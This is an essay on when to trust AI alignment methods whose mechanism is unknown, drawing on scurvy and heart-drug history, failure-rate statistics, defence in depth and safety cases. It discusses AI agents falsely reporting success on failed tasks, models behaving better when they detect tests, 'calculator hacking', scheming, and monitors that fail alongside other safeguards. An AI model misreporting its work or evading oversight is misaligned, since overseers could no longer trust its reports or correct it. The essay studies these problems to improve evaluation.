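Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that understanding becomes necessary when people push a technology far outside its normal conditions. For example, as engineers raised the pressures and temperatures of steam engines, fatal accidents led the British and French governments to investigate, and safety came to require a deeper theory. This argument is a response to the broader objection that trial and error has brought machine learning this far and may be enough for alignment too. LeCun's defence of practice before theory supports a similar view.

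Safety valves, stronger boilers and regular inspections also prevented steam boiler explosions, and engineers did not need thermodynamics to develop them. But those engineers could read a boiler's pressure from a gauge and see how close they were to danger, whereas developers have no comparable gauge for how a model will behave in an unfamiliar situation.

### Small and correctable failures

Most safety failures of today's chatbots are minor. A model uses a rude word or refuses a harmless request, and its developers correct the fault in the next version. A capability failure can be worse, since a large failed training run may waste months of work. If the concern is how much damage a failure does, it seems arbitrary to separate all safety techniques from all capability techniques.

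The objection is right about typical failures, but the total cost may depend on unusual ones. Suppose one kind of failure happens 1,000 times a year and costs $100 each time, while another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $1 billion. The expected yearly cost is $100,000 for the common failure and $1 million for the rare one. Records from most years would contain only the common failure.

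Soares goes further and expects some failures to be irreversible. This depends on a prediction about AI capable of overpowering humanity, which many people reject. The argument here depends only on the weaker point that nobody can correct a failure before noticing it. In the discussion of the same post, one of Soares's defenders compares machine learning to ancient medicine, with a few shallow rules of thumb in place of centuries of experience. In two well-documented cases from much more recent medicine, belief in a wrong mechanism hid a failure.

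### Lemons and limes

Scurvy once killed many sailors on long voyages. The cause is a lack of vitamin C, which nobody isolated until the 20th century, but sailors had known for centuries that oranges and lemons cured it. Chick's *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* reports that the naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 patients with scurvy in 1780, and two in the five years from 1806 to 1810, after the Royal Navy had adopted a regular ration of lemon juice in 1795.

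Many people credited the cure to the acid in the juice. In 1800 the naval physician Trotter reported in *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid* that crystals of citric acid worked as well as fresh fruit. This was in effect a substitution test, and its result wrongly supported the acid explanation. Pure citric acid contains no vitamin C, so the patients must have recovered for some other reason, perhaps an impurity in the crystals or something else they ate.

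James Lind had already obtained better evidence in 1747, when he gave six treatments to six pairs of sailors with scurvy. One pair received vinegar and another diluted sulphuric acid, but the pair given oranges and lemons recovered fastest. Despite this result, Anderson still held the acid theory a century later, claiming in *On the Recent Differences of Opinion as to the Cause of Scurvy* that the more acid a fruit was, the better it worked. Anderson knew that vinegar often failed and explained this by supposing it acted less powerfully and less uniformly than citric acid.

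In about 1860, the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, which are more acidic. Maciej Cegłowski writes on his blog Idle Words (2010) that the main motive was a preference for buying from British colonies. People also used "lemon" and "lime" loosely for either fruit. The acid theory removed a reason to test the new juice and even made limes look like an improvement, though it did not cause the switch by itself.

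*The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918) reports animal experiments in which fresh lime juice had about a quarter of the potency of fresh lemon juice, and preserved lime juice, the kind sailors drank, was useless. Hardly anyone had noticed because scurvy can take four to eight months to appear and steamships had made most voyages shorter than that. The navy had used lime juice widely, but mostly on voyages too short to show whether it worked.

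Arctic expeditions faced harder conditions. The crew of the *Investigator*, which sailed in 1850 with lemon juice, stayed almost free of scurvy for two years. George Nares's 1875 expedition carried lime juice and had severe scurvy by the end of its first winter. An official inquiry could not explain the difference.

The false mechanism also led doctors to doubt that fruit could cure scurvy, since lime juice was acid and had failed. Many came to blame tainted meat instead. According to *Scurvy among the Troops* (1900), one professor attributed the disease to an excess of acid in food and proposed to restore the blood's alkalinity. Robert Falcon Scott's two Antarctic expeditions chose their provisions based on the tainted-meat theory. On the first, as Idle Words recounts, a sledging party returned with scurvy after only three weeks away. Chick has little doubt that Scott and his companions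 had scurvy when they died on the second.

The acid theory of scurvy was harmless as long as the navy kept supplying lemons. It became dangerous when people used it to judge a substitute, and again when they had to explain why the substitute failed. A developer could make the same mistake by replacing expensive safety data with cheaper data that preserve only the feature the developer thinks is important.

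### Steadier heartbeats and more deaths

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The extra beats can develop into a chaotic rhythm in which the heart no longer pumps blood. Doctors therefore expected that drugs that suppress the extra beats would save lives. In the terms used for deep learning, the extra beats were the mediator and survival was the benefit. According to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, hospitals treated the beats for two decades without empirical evidence for doing so.

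The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) finally counted deaths as well as extra heartbeats. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) describes a first stage in which the drugs suppressed extra beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%). The researchers then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial.

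*Final report CAST study* (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991) gives 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%), or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. An individual doctor could hardly have detected this. Among 20 such patients, a doctor should expect about 0.7 deaths in ten months without the drugs and 1.7 with them. All 20 were already known to be at risk, and the heart monitor showed the drugs working as intended.

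Philosophers of medicine disagree about the lesson of CAST (Leefmann, 2021, *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*). Jeremy Howick takes it as a reason to trust trials of outcomes over reasoning about mechanisms. Bennett Holman replies that experts had disagreed about the mechanism all along. Even Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the idea that extra beats lead to sudden death, thought only a minority of patients needed treatment. Drug companies funded the chairman of a conference that endorsed suppression of extra beats as adequate evidence for approving a drug. The companies then promoted the idea to doctors.

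Holman's account helps explain why people relied on a contested idea instead of evidence about survival, though it doesn't show that the mechanism was right. The suppression of irregular heartbeats was quick and cheap to measure, and drug companies gained by treating it as sufficient evidence. AI companies have a similar incentive to report how often a model refuses bad requests in a test. Soares complains that they already use "alignment" for superficial results of this kind.

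Later heart trials also give reason to distrust theories that predict danger. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* describes d-sotalol, a drug that affects heart rhythm in a different way and also raised the death rate, from 3.1% to 5.0%. Amiodarone lengthens an interval in the heartbeat, which drug regulators treat as a warning sign. Current screening rules might have kept it off the market, but trials showed it to be one of the safer drugs for heart rhythm.

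Trials also have limits. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the CAST result to kinds of heart disease that the trial had not included. These doctors also had to judge which patients were similar enough to those in the trial, and the trial's results could not settle that.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Many medical treatments have also helped patients without an accepted mechanism. Surgeons have relied on general anaesthesia since the 1840s, but *General Anesthetic Actions on GABAA Receptors* notes that it developed without a rational theory of how the drugs act on the body's molecules. Doctors first used paracetamol in 1887, and according to *Mechanism of action, potency and efficacy*, its American label still lists the precise mechanism as not established. *Paracetamol* describes a series of conflicting explanations, including a proposed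 target enzyme whose importance in humans later studies mostly failed to confirm. Doctors could keep prescribing the drug while the explanations changed.

Lithium, in psychiatric use since 1949, suggests that a treatment can be suitable for serious uses without a known mechanism. Doctors prescribe it for years at a time to prevent episodes of bipolar disorder, which carries a high risk of suicide. *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action* says that scientists still do not fully understand how it works, but they have long records of patient outcomes. *Lithium as a Potential Senostatic Agent in Central Nervous System Aging* cites an analysis of 15,384 patients in Catalonia in which those who took lithium had a 31% lower risk of death. Treatment was not randomized, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

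The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can likewise approve a drug without a known mechanism if the drug is safe and has some effect, according to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* lists 49 of 583 new drugs that the agency approved between 2013 and 2023, or about 8%, as having unclear mechanisms.

A safety technique can therefore be trustworthy even when its mechanism is unknown. Doctors admit they don't know how lithium works, and they watch what happens to patients who take it. They were confident they knew how the heart drugs worked, so they monitored the heartbeat instead of survival. That false belief did more harm than ignorance would have done, because it made evidence about survival seem unnecessary.

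Long experience with a drug is also better evidence than a model's record in safety tests. A language model, unlike a patient's heart, may behave better because it is being tested. Paracetamol also stays the same, whereas developers apply a safety method to a new and usually more capable model every few months. Decades of good results with one model would be reassuring about that model, but no model stays in use that long.

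The original argument is too broad. A wrong mechanism is most harmful when people rely on it instead of measuring the outcome they care about, or use it to justify applying a technique in new conditions. Developers of safety techniques are under more pressure to do both, because the outcomes they care about are often rare, delayed or hidden. A method for making a chatbot more polite is an exception, because anyone can read the chatbot's answers and correct them, so being wrong about why the method works does little harm. Conversely, a wrong mechanism matters more than usual for a capability technique with dangerous side effects that nobody measures.

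## When to trust an alignment method whose mechanism is unknown

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that writes software and sometimes reports success on tasks it failed. In a test on 3,000 tasks drawn at random from customers' records, the agent makes 60 false reports, a rate of 2%. The company then trains a copy of the agent on examples of other agents admitting failure, and the copy makes no false reports on the same tasks. The company calls this method "report training" and says it works by giving the agent a clearer internal record of whether its work succeeded.

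The company needs different evidence for each of its three claims: that report training lowered the measured rate, that the rate will stay low in use, and that the clearer record is the reason.

Showing that report training lowered the measured rate requires a fair comparison and graders who can recognise a false report. A drop from 60 to zero is too large to be luck, but a third copy, trained equally long on ordinary examples, would show whether the admissions caused the drop. Predicting a low rate in use requires test tasks that resemble future ones and an agent that behaves the same way in both. The claim about the internal record needs experiments on the record itself, though report training could keep working for customers even if the company's explanation were wrong.

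### What 3,000 clean tests show

The 95% upper limit of about 3/*n* after *n* independent tests without a failure comes from setting the chance of such a result, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, to 5%, where *p* is the true failure rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If an agent makes no false reports in 3,000 tests, the upper limit on its false-report rate is about 0.1%. At that rate, it would make 100,000 false reports in 100 million tasks. Lowering the limit to one in 100 million would take about 300 million tests without a false report.

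A test with no failures can still be used to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that this kind of calculation is well established in mechanical and electrical engineering. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies it to language models that translate English into a formal language for system designs. All 604 cases ended without errors, which gives an upper limit of about 0.5% on the error rate, but only for cases from the same mixture of prompts and models.

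The count also depends on what qualifies as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses three definitions of failure, the broadest of which includes gibberish, and multiplies the failure rate under each by the expected number of queries. One model produced gibberish in 6.1% of its answers, while another produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.1%.

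The classic Good–Turing formula estimates the chance that the next test session will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. It divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of sessions, so six such types in 3,000 sessions would give 0.2%. A developer who checks the results after every session and stops when they look good can't rely on this formula. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on the same chance that remains valid whenever testing stops. The limit still requires independent sessions, drawn either from the tasks the system will face in use or from a set that differs from them in a known way.

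Running each question only once can also miss harmful answers, because a question that usually gets a safe answer may occasionally get a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each question was to produce a harmful output. They then used the ten riskiest questions in a small set to estimate the highest risks in a much larger set. When they used 900 questions to forecast misuse risks among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to give early warning but not to guarantee safety. The method also assumes that both sets come from the same source.

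### Whether tests resemble use

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested how well OpenAI could predict misbehaviour in real use. They took the openings of past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and compared how often it misbehaved with how often it did so after release. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

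Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would be unchanged from the previous model. They did better on behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

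In the same experiments, Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, and it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional safety tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, the 0.1% limit does not apply to its behaviour in use. The same doubt applies to real results with no failures. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four frontier models.

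Realistic tests can still miss rare failures. A simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million.

### Testing the explanation for report training

To test its explanation, the company must first define the internal record precisely enough to measure it. Suppose it trains a simple classifier to predict whether the task succeeded from the agent's activations just before the agent writes a report. The classifier's accuracy is the mediator, and it is 70% before report training. A rival explanation is that the agent has learned to admit failure only where an automatic check could expose a lie. The table applies the four tests of a stated mechanism.

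| Test | What the company does | Result that counts against its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Trains a new classifier after report training | Accuracy is still 70% |
| Blocking | Adds a penalty that keeps accuracy at 70% during report training | False reports still fall from 2% to almost zero |
| Substitution | Replaces report training with practice at predicting whether code will run | Accuracy rises to 95%, but false reports stay at 2% |
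| Transfer | Gives the trained agent tasks that no automatic check can grade | The record is clear, but false reports return |

The blocking result would be the strongest evidence against the explanation, but it is also the easiest to misread, because the agent might respond to the penalty by storing the same record in a form that the classifier can't detect. The company should therefore look for the record with several new and more flexible classifiers before concluding that the agent doesn't need it. The substitution result would be weaker evidence against the explanation. An agent can know that it failed and still lie, so a clear record might be necessary for honesty but not sufficient.

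If the explanation proved wrong, the drop from 60 false reports to zero would still be real. The company could keep using report training for tasks like those in the test, but it would have lost its main reason for expecting honest reports on very different tasks.

### Defence in depth

Developers usually combine several safeguards, an approach called defence in depth, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail at once. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the benefit depends on the failures being unrelated. If ten methods each failed 10% of the time, independently of one another, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always failed together, the combination would fail 10% of the time, no better than one method alone.

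Even partial correlation removes much of the benefit. If two methods each fail with probability *p*, and *r* is the correlation between their failures, the chance that both fail is

*p*² + *r* *p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 10%, this is 1% when *r* is 0 and 5.5% when *r* is 0.5.

Dung and Mai compared human feedback, AI feedback and five other alignment techniques. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, and in debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. Representation engineering changes activations linked to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts for AIs to solve, then trains a stronger AI on the combined results. The table gives the ratings from the conference version (Dung and Mai, 2026). A "yes" means that a condition could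 make the technique fail.

| Technique | Too costly to adopt | Extreme or sudden capability gains | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Answers hard to judge | Dangerous generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
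| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The three techniques that are easiest to add to current training have almost the same weaknesses, so combining them may add little protection. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because for each problem in the table except dangerous generalization, at least one of the two avoids it.

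Dung and Mai based these ratings on judgement rather than measurement, and they call their analysis exploratory. The ratings also don't fully match the paper's text, which says iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, although the table rates it as prone to neither. Two techniques with the same weakness might still fail on different occasions, so the table can't supply a value for *r*.

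A wrong explanation can make safeguards look more independent than they are. Suppose the company adds a monitor that reads the agent's internal record and raises an alarm when a report contradicts it. Report training and the monitor use different software, and each misses 10% of failed tasks of an unfamiliar kind. The company multiplies the two rates and expects both safeguards to miss only 1% of these failures. But both depend on the agent keeping an accurate record. When the record is wrong, the agent reports success and the monitor finds no contradiction, so both miss the same 10%. Having a person run the finished program would help more than improving the monitor, because that check doesn't use the record.

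### Evidence from behaviour and from inside the model

The best argument for studying mechanisms is that a correct explanation can let people predict failures under untested conditions. If the company found that the agent's record fades as a task gets longer, it could expect false reports on week-long projects before running one. It could not learn this from one-hour tasks, no matter how many it tested.

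However, researchers have also had to revise explanations drawn from model internals. They first explained that preference training reduces toxic text by making toxic neurons less active, but this accounts for about a quarter of the effect or less. A developer who had used those neurons to measure safety would have missed most of what the training changed. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend validating such internal indicators before using them as safety metrics. Behavioural tests avoid this problem because they count the false reports directly.

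When behavioural and internal evidence conflict under tested conditions, the behavioural evidence should decide. A clear internal record is not a reason to trust an agent that keeps making false reports. Past behaviour is a weak guide far from the tested conditions, where trust in an explanation should depend roughly on how well it has predicted results. The company could write down a prediction of how long a task must be before false reports return, then test it. Several correct predictions on new kinds of task would support its explanation better than any number of classifier readings on old ones.

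### What safety cases ask about mechanism

A "safety case", as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term, is an organised argument that a system is safe to train or deploy in a specified setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, but their use for advanced AI is new, and *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, lists open questions about how to write them.

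Some safety engineers think AI developers have borrowed the name without enough of the practice. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to calling a model safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it before release. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not just because they don't crash in tests. By this standard, the company would have to count false reports and also explain how report training reduces them.

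An external review of a Google DeepMind safety case shows how a theory can fail even when the test results remain valid. DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm by scheming only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation, and that tests showed it did not. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) questions whether harm requires such stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, though nobody had hidden anything. The accident doesn't show what a scheming model could do, but it shows that one change can pass ordinary checks and cause enormous damage. The reviewers recommend examining the theory behind every step of a safety case, and conclude that tests of behaviour alone cannot justify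 a decision with very high stakes.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) tries to build a safety case on a mechanism. Its central evidence is a theory of why training by debate should make a research agent honest. The argument needs four claims to hold: the agent has learned to debate well, debating well implies that it is mostly honest, it will stay honest in use, and the setting can tolerate occasional errors. Buhl and colleagues list possible objections to each claim and leave some of the spaces for evidence blank. They do not think anyone can make a strong case of this kind with current techniques.

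A full explanation may not always be necessary. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, accept simplified explanations that are "true enough" for the decision at hand. They ask decision-makers to keep a register of what they do not understand and to record whether the decision depends on each item. If it does, the decision-maker must learn what is missing, justify relying on someone who does understand, or hold off on the decision. The researchers tried this approach on two scenarios but have not yet shown that it can reveal whether a decision-maker really understands a system.

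In such a register, the same gap in understanding could matter for one use of report training and not for another. If a programmer runs all the agent's code before anyone uses it, a false report wastes an hour, and the company can rely on the measured rate without knowing why the training works. If the agent installs its own code in hospital equipment overnight, people may not notice a false report until the equipment fails. The company would then be relying on its explanation of why the training works in conditions it had never tested, and it should not release the agent until that explanation has passed the blocking and transfer tests.
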